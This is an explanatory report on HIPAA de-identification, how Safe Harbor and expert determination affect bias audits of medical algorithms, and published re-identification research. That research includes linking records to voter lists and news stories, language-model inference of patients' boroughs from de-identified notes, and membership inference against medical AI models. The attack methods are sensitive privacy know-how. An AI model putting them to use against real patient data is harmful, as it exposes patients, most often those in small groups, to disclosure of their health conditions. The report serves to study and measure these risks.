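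The table groups the 18 entries by what a bias audit loses without them.

| Identifiers to remove | Entries | What a bias audit loses |
|---|---|---|
| Names; telephone, fax, Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers; email, web and IP addresses; vehicle and device identifiers | 13 | Little, once the holder has joined each patient's records |
| Fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers; full-face photographs and similar images | 2 | Little, unless the algorithm analyses voices or faces |
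| Any other unique number, characteristic or code | 1 | Depends on the file; an unusual occupation can count |
| Geography smaller than a state, except the first three digits of most ZIP codes | 1 | Comparisons between neighbourhoods, cities or counties |
| All parts of dates except the year, and ages over 89 | 1 | Delays in hours or days, seasonal patterns, differences among the oldest patients |

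To show which records belong to the same patient, the hospital can replace the medical record number with a random code. The hospital must not derive the code from information about the patient or disclose the key.

HHS generally requires a hospital using Safe Harbor to remove codes derived from protected health information, which makes it hard to match patients across institutions. Without that rule, a hospital and an insurer could each run their patients' Social Security numbers through the same hash function, a formula that turns a number into a scrambled code, and then match the codes. But there are only a billion possible nine-digit numbers, so anyone with the formula could try them all to find the number behind each code. HHS also rules out fragments such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number.

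Doctors' names may stay in the file because the list covers patients and people connected to them, not the people who treat them. An auditor could therefore check whether an algorithm's errors cluster among one doctor's patients.

### Geography, dates and ages over 89

A hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if the ZIP codes that start with those digits together contain more than 20,000 people. Otherwise it must replace the digits with 000. HHS lists 17 prefixes that did not meet this threshold in the 2000 census, including 036 and 821, and tells hospitals to use newer population figures where they exist.

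Most of these regions are far larger than the minimum. Three digits allow at most 1,000 regions, so in a country of more than 330 million people the average region has over 330,000 residents. A census tract, which researchers often use as a proxy for a neighbourhood, has about 4,000. The UC Davis comparison of neighbourhoods relied on home addresses, so nobody could repeat it on a Safe Harbor copy of the same records.

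The limit on dates applies to laboratory tests as well as admissions, discharges, births and deaths.

Ages up to 89 may stay, but the hospital must merge all older patients into a single category of 90 or over. It must also hide any year that would reveal an older age. In HHS's example, a patient born in 1910 received care in 2010, so the file should give the year of birth as "on or before 1920". The SOFA-2 audit could have followed this rule and still reached its result for patients aged 75 and over. An audit of an algorithm for nursing homes would lose more, because the merged category would hide whether errors kept rising after age 90.

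### A sepsis alert and patients' neighbourhoods

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. Suppose a hospital's algorithm monitors vital signs and blood tests and alerts a nurse when it detects sepsis, and an auditor wants to know whether the alert comes later for patients from poor neighbourhoods. For each patient, the auditor needs the hour when signs of sepsis began, the hour of the alert, and a home area small enough to be mostly poor or mostly well-off.

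The table shows the records of two invented patients, Hale and Moss, as the hospital holds them, after Safe Harbor de-identification, and with their dates shifted.

| Field | Hospital's record | Under Safe Harbor | With shifted dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale: home ZIP code | 12345 (poor) | 123 | 123 |
| Hale: first signs | Friday 3 May 2024, 22:00 | 2024 | Sunday 24 March 2024, 22:00 |
| Hale: alert | Saturday 4 May 2024, 03:00 | 2024 | Monday 25 March 2024, 03:00 |
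| Hale: delay | 5 hours | Unknown | 5 hours |
| Moss: home ZIP code | 12399 (well-off) | 123 | 123 |
| Moss: first signs | Wednesday 11 September 2024, 09:00 | 2024 | Sunday 15 December 2024, 09:00 |
| Moss: alert | Wednesday 11 September 2024, 11:00 | 2024 | Sunday 15 December 2024, 11:00 |
| Moss: delay | 2 hours | Unknown | 2 hours |

Under Safe Harbor the two records look the same. Both patients live in region 123, and both had sepsis and an alert in 2024.

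Restoring the hours would not be enough to make the audit work. Suppose the alert takes five hours on average for patients from poor neighbourhoods and two hours for everyone else. If 30% of patients in region 123 and 20% in region 124 come from poor neighbourhoods, the average delays are 2.9 and 2.6 hours. The auditor would see an 18-minute gap between the regions, although patients from poor neighbourhoods wait three hours longer than everyone else. At a hospital that draws nearly all its patients from one region, the auditor could not compare regions.

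The hospital could instead do the calculation itself and publish only the results, "5 hours" and "poor neighbourhood". It is unclear whether Safe Harbor allows this. HHS bars "parts or derivatives" of the listed identifiers, and the delay is derived from two dates and the label from an address. But a patient's age is also derived from a date, and the rule removes only ages over 89, so it can't forbid everything calculated from a date. A delay of five hours also doesn't indicate when in the year it happened. The neighbourhood label is harder to defend because it slightly narrows down where the patient lives.

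A hospital that wants more certainty can ask an expert to approve the file. It can also sign a data use agreement and share a limited data set, which keeps true dates and five-digit ZIP codes.

### Shifting each patient's dates

To shift dates, the holder picks a random number of days for each patient and moves all of that patient's dates by that number. In the table, Hale's dates move back 40 days and Moss's move forward 95. This preserves every interval within a patient's record, including the delay before an alert, the length of a stay and the time between a discharge and the next admission. For the sepsis audit, shifting would solve the problem of missing hours but not of missing neighbourhoods.

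Shifting dates breaks their link to the real calendar. Hale fell ill on a Friday night, but the shifted record gives a Sunday night, which would mislead an auditor who suspected weekend staffing. The holder could prevent this by shifting dates only by whole weeks. Seasons and the algorithm's history are harder to preserve. If the vendor updated the alert on 1 October, Moss's September case would appear to come after the update. The auditor also cannot tell how busy the ward was, because patients who were there on the same day now have different dates.

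HHS's answers about dates under Safe Harbor do not mention shifting. Shifted dates fail the standard on a strict reading, because they contain a day and month derived from real ones, but pass on a looser reading, because the patient's true day and month are gone. Anyone who knows one true date, such as the day a neighbour went into hospital, and finds that patient's record can work out the shift and recover all the other dates. A holder who wants to publish shifted dates is therefore safer using expert determination.

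### Actual knowledge

A hospital can't use Safe Harbor if it has actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone, which HHS defines as "clear and direct knowledge." In one HHS example, a record describes the patient as a former president of the state university. Occupation is not on the list of identifiers, but the hospital would have to remove it from that record. In other examples, the hospital knows that the press covered a patient's birth of an unusually large number of children at once, or the recipient has told the hospital that it has a way to identify the patients.

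The actual-knowledge condition is narrow. HHS does not consider a hospital to have actual knowledge just because its staff have read studies in which researchers re-identified patients, since it does not expect the hospital to assume that every recipient has those skills. HHS meant Safe Harbor to be simple, so the hospital doesn't have to count how many patients share a combination of race, age and diagnosis.

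Safe Harbor lets small racial groups stay in the file at full detail, which helps an auditor but also leaves those patients more exposed. Even in data that meet Safe Harbor, the only American Indian woman of her age in a region is easier to identify than one of several thousand White women.

### Identifiers in doctors' notes

The rule applies to both tables and free text, so the hospital must remove a listed identifier from a doctor's note if it is recognisable as one. Some entries are ambiguous, such as "5/97", which might be a date or a ratio. HHS would let a hospital keep "Newark, NJ" if it stood alone in an intake note, because it might refer to the patient's home, a previous doctor's location or the site of a car accident.

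Notes can matter a great deal to an audit because they may record when symptoms began or why a doctor ignored an alert, and some algorithms use them as input. But a large hospital has too many notes to check by hand, so it relies on software to find the names.

*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested whether software that removes names from medical records protects all patients equally. The researchers made 16 sets of 20 first names and 20 last names. The sets differed in gender, race, popularity and the decade when the names were popular. The researchers filled each of 100 templates, based on real hospital discharge records, ten times per set, which produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 name mentions. They then ran nine tools on the notes: three general language-processing libraries, three commercial services and three programs built for de-identification.

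The table shows the share of names each tool caught. The last two columns show how unevenly it caught them, measured as the average distance, in percentage points, between each group's rate and the overall rate. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The researchers also tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

| Tool | Names caught | Distance by race | Distance by gender |
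|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 97.4% | 0.6* | 0.3* |
| Microsoft | 96.0% | 2.3* | 0.3* |
| NeuroNER | 94.4% | 4.5* | 0.1 |
| Amazon | 92.5% | 2.2* | 0.5* |
| Stanza | 88.1% | 1.6* | 0.2* |
| Google | 86.9% | 2.5* | 0.9* |
| Philter | 79.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MIST | 75.1% | 2.2* | 1.3* |
| spaCy | 62.9% | 1.3* | 0.2* |
| GPT-4 | 98.0% | 0.1 | 0.6* |

Eight of the nine original tools had a significant racial gap. All three commercial services caught White and Hispanic names more often than Black and Asian ones. NeuroNER did worst on Asian names, which it caught about nine points less often than its average for the four racial groups.

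The gender gaps were smaller, and where they existed the tools missed more men's names than women's. The two gender groups are equal in size, so the gap between them is twice the figure in the table, or about 2.6 points for MIST.

Philter performed the same for all groups, but it caught only 79% of names, and about three-quarters of what it flagged as names were not names. A hospital using it would delete a lot of clinical text and still leave many names in.

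Names are hard to catch partly because some are also ordinary words. "An", an Asian woman's first name in the test, was the hardest to catch, and "Cleveland" was among the hardest. But this does not explain the racial gap, because most tools still ranked the racial groups in much the same order when the researchers tested only first names with other English meanings, such as Faith, Ivory and Young.

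NeuroNER's performance depended heavily on the names in its training data. When the researchers retrained it on clinical notes with names drawn from all 16 sets and tested it on names it had not seen, its catch rate rose from 95.3% to 97.8% and the gap by race fell from 4.4 points to 1.9. When they retrained it on the same kind of notes with only the most popular names, the catch rate fell to 86.5% and the gap grew to 6.5 points.

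GPT-4 did better than all nine tools, with almost no racial gap and a small gender gap. Language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so current ones probably do at least as well, but this test does not cover them. A hospital that sends raw notes to an outside company's model is disclosing PHI, so it needs a business associate agreement that allows the company to de-identify the notes.

The test notes had about seven mentions of names each, so a tool that missed 2% of mentions at random would leave a name in roughly one note in seven, though some of those names would belong to doctors. With most of the 2023 tools, the patients whose names remained would more often have been Black or Asian. Xiao and colleagues reject leaving such groups out of shared data to protect them, because algorithms trained on the remaining records would work poorly for those groups.

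### The standard and the guidance in 2026

HHS has not amended any part of section 164.514, which contains the Safe Harbor list, since June 2013, according to the eCFR text current to 16 July 2026. HHS published the accompanying *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* on 26 November 2012 and last reviewed the web version in February 2025. The web version still has the ZIP prefixes from the 2000 census, along with a statement that HHS will update them once the 2010 figures are available.

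The Privacy Rule amendments of November 2026 also seem to leave both de-identification methods unchanged, since Hellman lists no change to either. Two summaries of the rules HHS planned for 2026, Inside Privacy's *OMB Publishes 2026 Unified Agenda Signaling Upcoming Health Privacy and Interoperability Updates* (2026) and Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), do not mention de-identification either. In both, lawyers selected rules from a longer list, so they could have left out a minor proposal.

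One of the planned rules could also make bias audits harder by removing a source of information about AI tools. According to Fenwick, HHS proposed in December 2025 to drop the "model card" requirement for AI tools in certified health record software, which makes developers disclose how the tools work. Hospitals that use the tools would lose that information, as would auditors who rely on it.

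## The risk of re-identification and who bears it

HHS never meant Safe Harbor to remove all risk of re-identification. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Deven McGraw, then a deputy director at the HHS Office for Civil Rights, says that people who fault de-identification for leaving some risk misunderstand its purpose. The remaining risk depends on what an attacker already knows, and it is higher for some patients than for others.

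### Names, attributes and membership

Someone with access to de-identified records, or to a model trained on them, could link a record to a name, infer a fact about a patient, or learn that a patient's data are in the dataset.

Re-identification means linking a record to a named person. If a colleague of Ruth Ellison, the invented patient, knew her birth date, sex and ZIP code and found only one record that matched, the colleague would learn everything else in that record, including her heart failure.

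Attribute inference reveals a fact about a person without showing which record is theirs. Suppose a published file lists six Black women born in 1958 in Ellison's region, and all six have heart failure. A neighbour who knows that Ellison is in the file learns that she has heart failure.

Membership inference reveals only that someone's data are in a dataset or were used to train a model. That is a minor disclosure if the data cover everyone who visited a large hospital, but if they cover the patients of an HIV clinic, it effectively reveals that the person has HIV.

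### Linking records to a list of names

Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, showed in the 1990s that medical records without names could still be linked to people. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from her research group, she found the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, using only his date of birth, sex and ZIP code from a voter list.

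*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) used 1990 census counts to estimate how many Americans were exposed in the same way. The combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth was probably unique for 87% of the population, or 216 million of 248 million people. With the city or town in place of the ZIP code, the share was 53%, and with the county it was 18%.

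The voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, shows why the shares are so high. It covered five ZIP codes, two sexes and about a century of birth dates, which allows 365,000 combinations. Only 54,805 people were on the list, so most of them could have a unique combination. Race can narrow the search even faster. Sweeney gives the example of an Illinois ZIP code where, according to the census, only two Black women lived.

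The 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not fully explain the difference but suspected that the 1990 data gave ages within ZIP codes only in five-year bands. The table shows the share of people in 2000 whose combination of sex, date of birth and location was unique.

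| Date of birth given as | With five-digit ZIP code | With county |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Month and year | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

The day and month of birth matter so much because they split a group into 365 parts. A typical American under 50 is one of about 200 people with the same sex, ZIP code and year of birth. The chance that none of the other 199 shares that person's birthday is (364/365)^199, or about 58%. The risk is fairly even up to age 50 and then rises quickly, because each ZIP code has fewer people of each older age.

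Sweeney estimates that 0.04% of people are unique on the facts that Safe Harbor leaves in the data, and HHS cites the same figure. The 87% and 63% figures are for data that do not meet Safe Harbor.

To name someone who is unique in the population, an attacker also needs a list that includes that person. Sweeney's team tried to name volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, who had posted their genetic and health information online. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that about 579 of them had given their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The team named 241 of these, or 42%, and the project confirmed that 97% of the names were right, counting nicknames as correct. Many of the others were probably missing from the voter rolls and other public records that the team searched.

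The volunteers' profiles contained the details that Safe Harbor removes. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, called the research important but did not accept that it discredited de-identification. Answering that objection required an attack on data that met the Safe Harbor standard.

### A field test of Safe Harbor data

In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues ran such a test on data from a 2006 environmental study. The study's researchers had interviewed residents of 50 California homes and measured pollutants in their air and dust. HIPAA did not apply to the study, but the team prepared a version of the data that met Safe Harbor. Two of the six authors acted as attackers and tried to name the participants, while the other four kept the real names and scored the guesses.

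The attackers knew from earlier publications that the participants came from three communities with about 3,000 adults in total. They used published summaries of the study, including the level of one pollutant in outdoor air, to sort the records by community with almost no errors. They then compared details of the homes with property records, and details of the participants with lists of residents.

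In Atchison Village, a housing cooperative with 32 participants, the attackers matched 11 records to one name each and got eight right, or 25% of the participants. For 15 of the 32, they produced a list of fewer than five names that included the right person. When the data gave birth years only in bands of ten or twenty years, which is stricter than Safe Harbor requires, they correctly named one participant.

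The attack produced no reliable matches for the other 18 participants. Some lived in a rental complex where the homes were nearly identical and tenants moved often. The rest lived in a rural town where the attackers had to rely on housing data collected years after the study, by which time some homes might have changed. Across all 50 participants, the success rate was 16%.

Even 16% is far above the 0.013% and 0.04% that earlier studies found for Safe Harbor data. Those studies matched people only on demographics, while the attackers here also used the number of rooms and the size of the home. But the result is not a re-identification rate for hospital records, which rarely describe patients' homes. The attackers also knew which few thousand adults to search, whereas the average three-digit ZIP region has hundreds of thousands of residents.

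Some hospital data come closer to these conditions than the regulation assumes. Sweeney and colleagues point out that if a small rural hospital publishes a file under its own name, anyone can guess where most of the patients live, even with the ZIP codes removed. They also suggest that prescription data and marketing lists of people with particular diseases could be used in the same way as property records were in their test. HIPAA does not cover all such data.

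Three of the 11 names in Atchison Village were wrong. Attackers who trust their method treat a wrong match like a right one, so a person can be harmed by someone else's record.

### Hospital records and local news

Most states collect records of hospital visits under their own laws, and many sell or publish these records, which HIPAA does not govern. Sweeney compared Washington State's records with news stories about people taken to hospital after accidents and assaults. Yoo, Thaler and colleagues later repeated the comparison for Maine and Vermont in *Risks to Patient Privacy*. They also tested versions of the data that they had edited to approximate Safe Harbor.

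| State | People named in the news | Matched to one record in the state's data | Matched after editing to approximate Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 81 | 35 (43%) | Not tested |
| Maine | 244 | 69 (28%) | 8 (3%) |
| Vermont | 47 | 16 (34%) | 5 (11%) |

In Washington, a journalist contacted patients and confirmed the matches. Yoo and colleagues did not contact anyone in Maine or Vermont and assumed that their matches were as accurate as Washington's. Their step-by-step counts for Maine add up to 61 matches, not 69. Their edited Maine file kept codes for seven towns with more than 20,000 residents. Safe Harbor does not allow town codes, whatever the town's size, so the 3% may be too high.

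The percentages apply to people whose injuries made the news, who are a tiny share of all patients. The Maine data covered 105,808 hospital stays, and the attack on the edited version matched eight people. But a relative, employer or neighbour might know the same kind of details that the news stories gave, such as a person's age, the hospital and the reason for the visit, and could use them to learn much more from the record. One matched record, of a student hit by a car, listed a history of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder.

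Race made some matches easier to confirm. When a record listed a race other than White, the researchers could check it against photographs of the person online. About 95% of the Maine records belonged to White patients, so few patients in the state would have fitted both the record and the photographs.

### Doctors' notes and language models

These attacks used tables of coded facts. Doctors' notes contain many more incidental details. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the notes still reveal about a patient's identity after software removes the identifiers. They collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and de-identified them with Philter, one of the programs in the earlier test of name removal.

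The researchers then trained a language model on 80% of the patients and used it to predict six facts about patients it had not seen: sex, borough, type of insurance, whether the home area was richer or poorer than the median, and the year and month of the note. The table shows how well it predicted the borough. The study reports AUROC as a percentage, so a score of 50 is no better than chance.

| Information the model had | AUROC for borough |
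|---|---|
| None | 50.00 |
| Diagnosis alone | 58.57 |
| De-identified note | 78.35 |
| Identified note | 82.78 |

A diagnosis gives a weak clue to where someone lives, since some illnesses are more common in some neighbourhoods. The rest of the note gives much stronger clues. In the researchers' invented example, a note says that a patient loves dressage, which suggests a wealthy area. Removing the identifiers lowered the AUROC by only 4.43 points, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the information about location comes from content that Safe Harbor leaves in. Some of it may instead come from identifiers that Philter missed, since it caught only 79% of names in the earlier test.

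The guesses about borough and month are attribute inferences because Safe Harbor removes both facts. The model was most accurate when guessing a patient's sex, which it got right more than 99.7% of the time, but Safe Harbor does not protect that information.

The simulated attacker tried to identify the patient by searching a patient database for everyone who matched these guesses and picking one person at random. The chance of success is the probability that the group contains the right patient, divided by the size of the group. For example, if the group contained the patient 17% of the time and had 50 members, the attacker would succeed 0.34% of the time.

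In the actual test, the researchers reached a rate of at most 0.34% with any combination of guesses, or about 58 of the roughly 17,000 patients. An attacker who ignored the notes and always guessed the most common values would have succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, so the notes made the attack about 37 times more effective.

For this result, Jiang and colleagues assumed for simplicity that the attacker already has a database of the complete patient population, including the facts that the model guesses. They acknowledge that an attacker with only part of the database would find the task harder. A hospital's full patient list is PHI, so few outsiders should have one. The attacker also needs notes with known answers to train the model, and the researchers used the hospital's own notes.

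The simulated attacker was weak in other respects. Its model dates from 2018 and has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the attacker made the final choice within each group at random. A 2026 model that could search the web for a patient's unusual hobby or accident might do much better, but the study did not test one.

The researchers also project their rate onto larger populations, estimating that about 170 patients in a database the size of MIMIC-IV and more than 800,000 residents of US cities would be exposed. These projections are doubtful because more people in a larger population fit the same six guesses, which lowers the chance of picking the right person.

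### Membership inference against medical AI

A hospital that keeps its records private may still release an AI model trained on them. In a membership inference attack, someone who has all or part of a patient's record runs it through the model and uses the output to judge whether the model was trained on that patient's data. This can work because a model's predictions often have slightly higher confidence for records in its training data. Removing names from the training data does not prevent the attack, because it relies on the medical content.

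In a membership inference attack, the attacker starts with data about a known person and learns only whether that person's data were in the training set. The attack doesn't identify the person behind an unknown record or reveal a missing field.

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk for individual patients. The researchers used seven datasets: two of chest x-rays and one each of skin images, eye scans, mammograms, heart tracings and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Each record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models, and the researchers could compare the confidence of those models' predictions for it with that of the other 100 or so.

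They scored each record by the chance that a model trained on it is more confident about it than a model that was not. The score is Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²)), where m₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of confidence among models trained on the record, m₀ and s₀ are the same for models not trained on it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If both standard deviations are 1, the score is 53%, close to a coin toss, when the averages differ by 0.1, and 98% when they differ by 3.

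Earlier audits mostly reported one success rate for a whole dataset, which can hide the patients most at risk. If ten of 10,000 patients had a score of 99% and the rest had 50%, the average would be 50.05%. That looks safe, but an attacker could be almost certain about those ten. In all seven datasets, Knolle and colleagues found that attacks did little better than chance overall but worked very well on a small number of patients.

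The number of exposed patients grew with the size of the model. In the skin dataset, no patients had a score of 95% or more with the smallest model, but about one in ten did with the largest, which was also better at diagnosis. One explanation is that a model has few similar examples to learn from when cases are rare, so it must fit some of them individually to handle them well.

The researchers then checked which groups appeared among the most exposed 1% of records in each dataset. The table shows how overrepresented some groups were compared with their share of all records.

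| Dataset | Group | Excess among the most exposed 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | Black patients | 31% |
| Emergency department | Patients insured by Medicaid | 126% |
| Emergency department | Patients with cancer | 18% |
| Mammograms | Findings that suggest cancer | 1,179% |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | 755% |

Medicaid is the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. If its patients accounted for 10% of all emergency records, an excess of 126% would mean they accounted for 22.6% of the most exposed 1%. It would not mean that most Medicaid patients were easy to re-identify, since the comparison covers only that 1% of records.

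Large excesses in risk occurred mostly in groups that supplied less than 20% of a dataset's records. Across all groups, though, the link between size and risk was only weak to moderate, so small group size is probably only part of the explanation. Many of the exposed groups are also those on which auditors most need more data.

The harm from revealing that a person is in a model's training data depends on whom the data covers. The emergency dataset comes from one Boston hospital, so membership shows that a person went to its emergency department. Membership is more sensitive for a model that predicts how well cancer immunotherapy will work, because it shows that the person has cancer. Ben Glocker, one of the study's authors, makes the same distinction in an article by Ntumba for Imperial College London, and says membership may reveal little when a model was trained on a broad population.

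Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available chest x-ray models using just one other public model instead of 200, and reached overall AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. However, the x-rays inside and outside each training set came from different hospitals, so the attack may partly have picked up differences between the hospitals' images.

Attackers need the patient's record, which is a bigger obstacle, but part of it can be enough. Some emergency patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only basic facts such as their age, sex, symptoms and vital signs. Training the models with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence them, reduced the risk.

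### Known cases and the limits of silence

Researchers carried out all of these attacks to measure the risk. In *Global healthcare fairness* (2022), Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues, who favour wider data sharing, looked for people who had actually been re-identified from open health data. They reviewed 65 results from a medical literature search, along with other relevant reports, and found few cases.

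They also searched more than 10,000 US news publications from September 2016 to September 2021 and found 186 stories about re-identification. Of these, 143 discussed it in the abstract, 20 covered research and 23 described an actual case. None of the 23 cases involved health data.

MIMIC, the family of Boston hospital databases that includes MIMIC-IV, has a similar record. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* reports no known re-identification of anyone in it since its first release in 1996, although thousands of papers have cited it. But MIMIC's users have to sign a data use agreement, so its record is weaker evidence about files that anyone can download. Leo Anthony Celi, who co-wrote the news search, also helped to create MIMIC-IV.

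Real cases exist outside the limits of the news search. A Canadian broadcaster obtained a government database of suspected drug reactions and matched one record to an obituary, according to *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports*. The record described a 26-year-old woman who had died while taking a medication. The broadcaster contacted her family and used her death as an example in a story about the drug. The news search covered only US publications, so it would probably have missed this case. The search also began three years after the journalist in Washington State contacted patients.

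The lack of reported cases is reasonable evidence that open health data have not caused widespread, visible harm. If criminals had been posting the names of MIMIC patients for years, someone would probably have noticed. Criminals also have easier targets. Seastedt and colleagues found that hacking accounted for 72% of the health data breaches reported to HHS over two years. Stolen hospital files often contain names, addresses and Social Security numbers, which are useful for fraud and are absent from de-identified files.

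The same lack of reports is much weaker evidence about re-identification done in secret. US law requires a hospital to report a breach that affects 500 or more patients, and an intruder may leave traces on its servers. But someone can match a downloaded file to a list of names on a private computer, and neither the hospital nor the patient would know. A jealous relative or a company that combines data for profit would have no reason to announce it.

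Many re-identifications could have happened without any being reported. If each had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 5% chance that none of 300 had come to light. Nobody knows the true chance, so the absence of reports can't provide a reliable estimate of how often re-identification happens.

Data use agreements may make weaknesses in the data even less likely to be reported. They commonly forbid recipients to re-identify anyone, which should deter honest users. But Yoo and colleagues argue that the ban also stops researchers from testing the data and reporting weaknesses, while companies with a financial motive may ignore it. They propose that states let approved researchers attempt re-identification if the researchers report the results to the state and do not disclose whom they identified.

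## Expert determination and the suppression of small groups

Safe Harbor removes dates and neighbourhoods but leaves a patient's race in the file, even if no one else in the region shares it. Expert determination has no fixed list, so a hospital can keep admission dates or small areas if an expert documents that the risk of re-identification is "very small". An expert who finds the risk too high must change the data, and the easiest change is often to delete the race of patients from small groups.

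### The "very small" standard

The expert must know accepted statistical and scientific methods for making information non-identifiable and have experience using them. HHS does not require a particular degree or certificate. In an investigation, HHS would review the expert's training and past de-identification work, and it can ask for the written analysis.

HHS sets no number for a "very small" risk of identification because the risk depends on who receives the data. The expert has to judge whether an "anticipated recipient" could identify a patient from the file, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. In HHS's example, a voter list was free in North Carolina but cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same patient details could be riskier to share in North Carolina. The expert may also consider a contract that limits who can use the data. The expert could therefore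 approve a file for a university researcher who signs such a contract but not for a public website.

The value of the research does not affect the standard. If the risk is more than very small, the expert can't approve the file, even if a bias audit needs it.

To judge each field, experts consider whether its value is stable, whether it appears in other sources alongside names, and how well it distinguishes people. A blood glucose result changes from test to test and rarely appears with a name outside healthcare, so it carries little risk. A birth date never changes and is in many public records. Without population figures, a cautious expert assumes that anyone who is unique in the file is also unique in the population. HHS gives the example of a file with one 25-year-old man from a region that has five. The expert doesn't know about the other four, so recommends deleting his record. This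 caution probably affects small racial groups the most, because their members are more often unique in a file.

The Privacy Rule sets no expiry date for an expert's approval, but some experts issue certificates for a limited period because computing power and outside data change. Data already released keep their de-identified status when the certificate lapses, but the hospital needs an expert to review the data again before it sends more to the same recipient. An auditor who receives monthly records to monitor an algorithm would depend on these renewals.

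Unlike Safe Harbor, expert determination also allows codes that a hash function derives from patient information, provided that the expert approves them and nobody discloses the key to the recipients. A hospital and an insurer that used the same secret key could each publish codes that let an auditor match their records.

### Thresholds that practitioners use

If an attacker knows that a patient is in a file and finds k records that match the patient, the chance of picking the right one is 1/k, so a limit on risk also sets a minimum group size. *Toolkit for Assessing and Mitigating Risk of Re-identification when Sharing Data* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier work proposed limits of 20% for general health information in public files and 5% for especially sensitive information. A drug company described in *Data privacy protection in scientific publications* used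 9%. *The Costs of Anonymization* tested three limits on clinical data.

| Highest risk for any patient | Smallest group | Where the limit appears |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | Test on clinical data |
| 20% | 5 | Proposal for general health information |
| About 9% | 11 | Drug company's publications; test on clinical data |
| 5% | 20 | Proposal for sensitive information |
| About 3% | 33 | Test on clinical data |

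Stricter limits on risk leave less detail. In the clinical data, one measure of the detail retained in the values was 87.6% when no patient's risk could exceed 50% and the average risk could not exceed 9%. It fell to 68.2% when no patient's risk could exceed 3%.

The risk is lower than 1/k if the attacker doesn't know whether the patient is in the file. Simon and colleagues worked with records from seven health systems, each serving fewer than 12% of the people in its state. They put the risk at 12% for a patient whose details are unique in the file, because an attacker who knows only that someone with those details lives in the state has at most a 12% chance of finding the right person. If the attacker learns which health system the patient uses, the risk rises to 100%.

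HHS endorses none of these numbers, so a hospital that deletes the race of small groups "because of HIPAA" is applying a threshold that it or its expert chose. Some covered entities also insist on de-identifying records before sharing them under a research exception that does not require it, according to *Dying in Darkness*, an article on the health data of American Indian and Alaska Native communities.

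### k-anonymity on eight patients

A file is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 others. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) defines this formally by grouping records with identical quasi-identifier values into equivalence classes and requiring |E| ≥ k for every class E.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the records of eight patients, one of them Ruth Ellison, with k = 4. No two patients are the same age, so each record is unique at first. The hospital starts with generalisation, which makes values coarser, by replacing ages with ten-year bands and cutting ZIP codes to three digits.

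| Patient | Age | Sex | Race | ZIP code | After generalisation | Records that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellison | 66 | Female | Black | 12345 | 60–69, female, Black, 123 | 4 |
| Price | 62 | Female | Black | 12399 | 60–69, female, Black, 123 | 4 |
| Grant | 69 | Female | Black | 12345 | 60–69, female, Black, 123 | 4 |
| Boyd | 60 | Female | Black | 12310 | 60–69, female, Black, 123 | 4 |
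| Kerr | 71 | Male | White | 12401 | 70–79, male, White, 124 | 3 |
| Lowe | 78 | Male | White | 12422 | 70–79, male, White, 124 | 3 |
| Shaw | 75 | Male | White | 12401 | 70–79, male, White, 124 | 3 |
| Tate | 73 | Male | American Indian | 12422 | 70–79, male, American Indian, 124 | 1 |

The four women now pass, but the four men do not. Wider age bands or larger regions would not help Tate, because the file has no other American Indian patient. The hospital could instead delete values or whole records, which is called suppression, or use broader race categories. In the table comparing these options, a blank counts as a possible match for any value.

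| Change | Values lost or blurred | Is the file 4-anonymous? |
|---|---|---|
| Blank Tate's age, sex or ZIP code | 1 | No, he is still the only American Indian patient |
| Blank Tate's race | 1 | Yes |
| Delete Tate's record | 4 | No, only three men remain |
| List all four men as "White or American Indian" | 4 | Yes |
| Blank everyone's race | 8 | Yes |
| Delete all four men's records | 16 | Yes |

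Blanking Tate's race is the smallest change that works. It removes only one of the file's 32 values, about 3%, but without that value the file has no information about American Indian patients as a group. This can happen without anyone intending to hide race. In *Implications of Data Anonymization on the Statistical Evidence of Disparity* (2022), Xu and Zhang write that data-removal methods commonly identify the people at risk and then delete the minimum needed to protect them. Such a method deletes a patient's race when race is what makes the patient stand out.

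Small groups need this treatment more often. *An Analytical Approach to Privacy and Performance Trade-Offs in Healthcare Data Sharing* (2025) found that 90% of Hispanic patients in its data (6,136 of 6,855) were vulnerable at a risk threshold of 5%, compared with 43% of non-Hispanic patients (46,700 of 109,739). All 245 patients who declined to give their ethnicity were also vulnerable.

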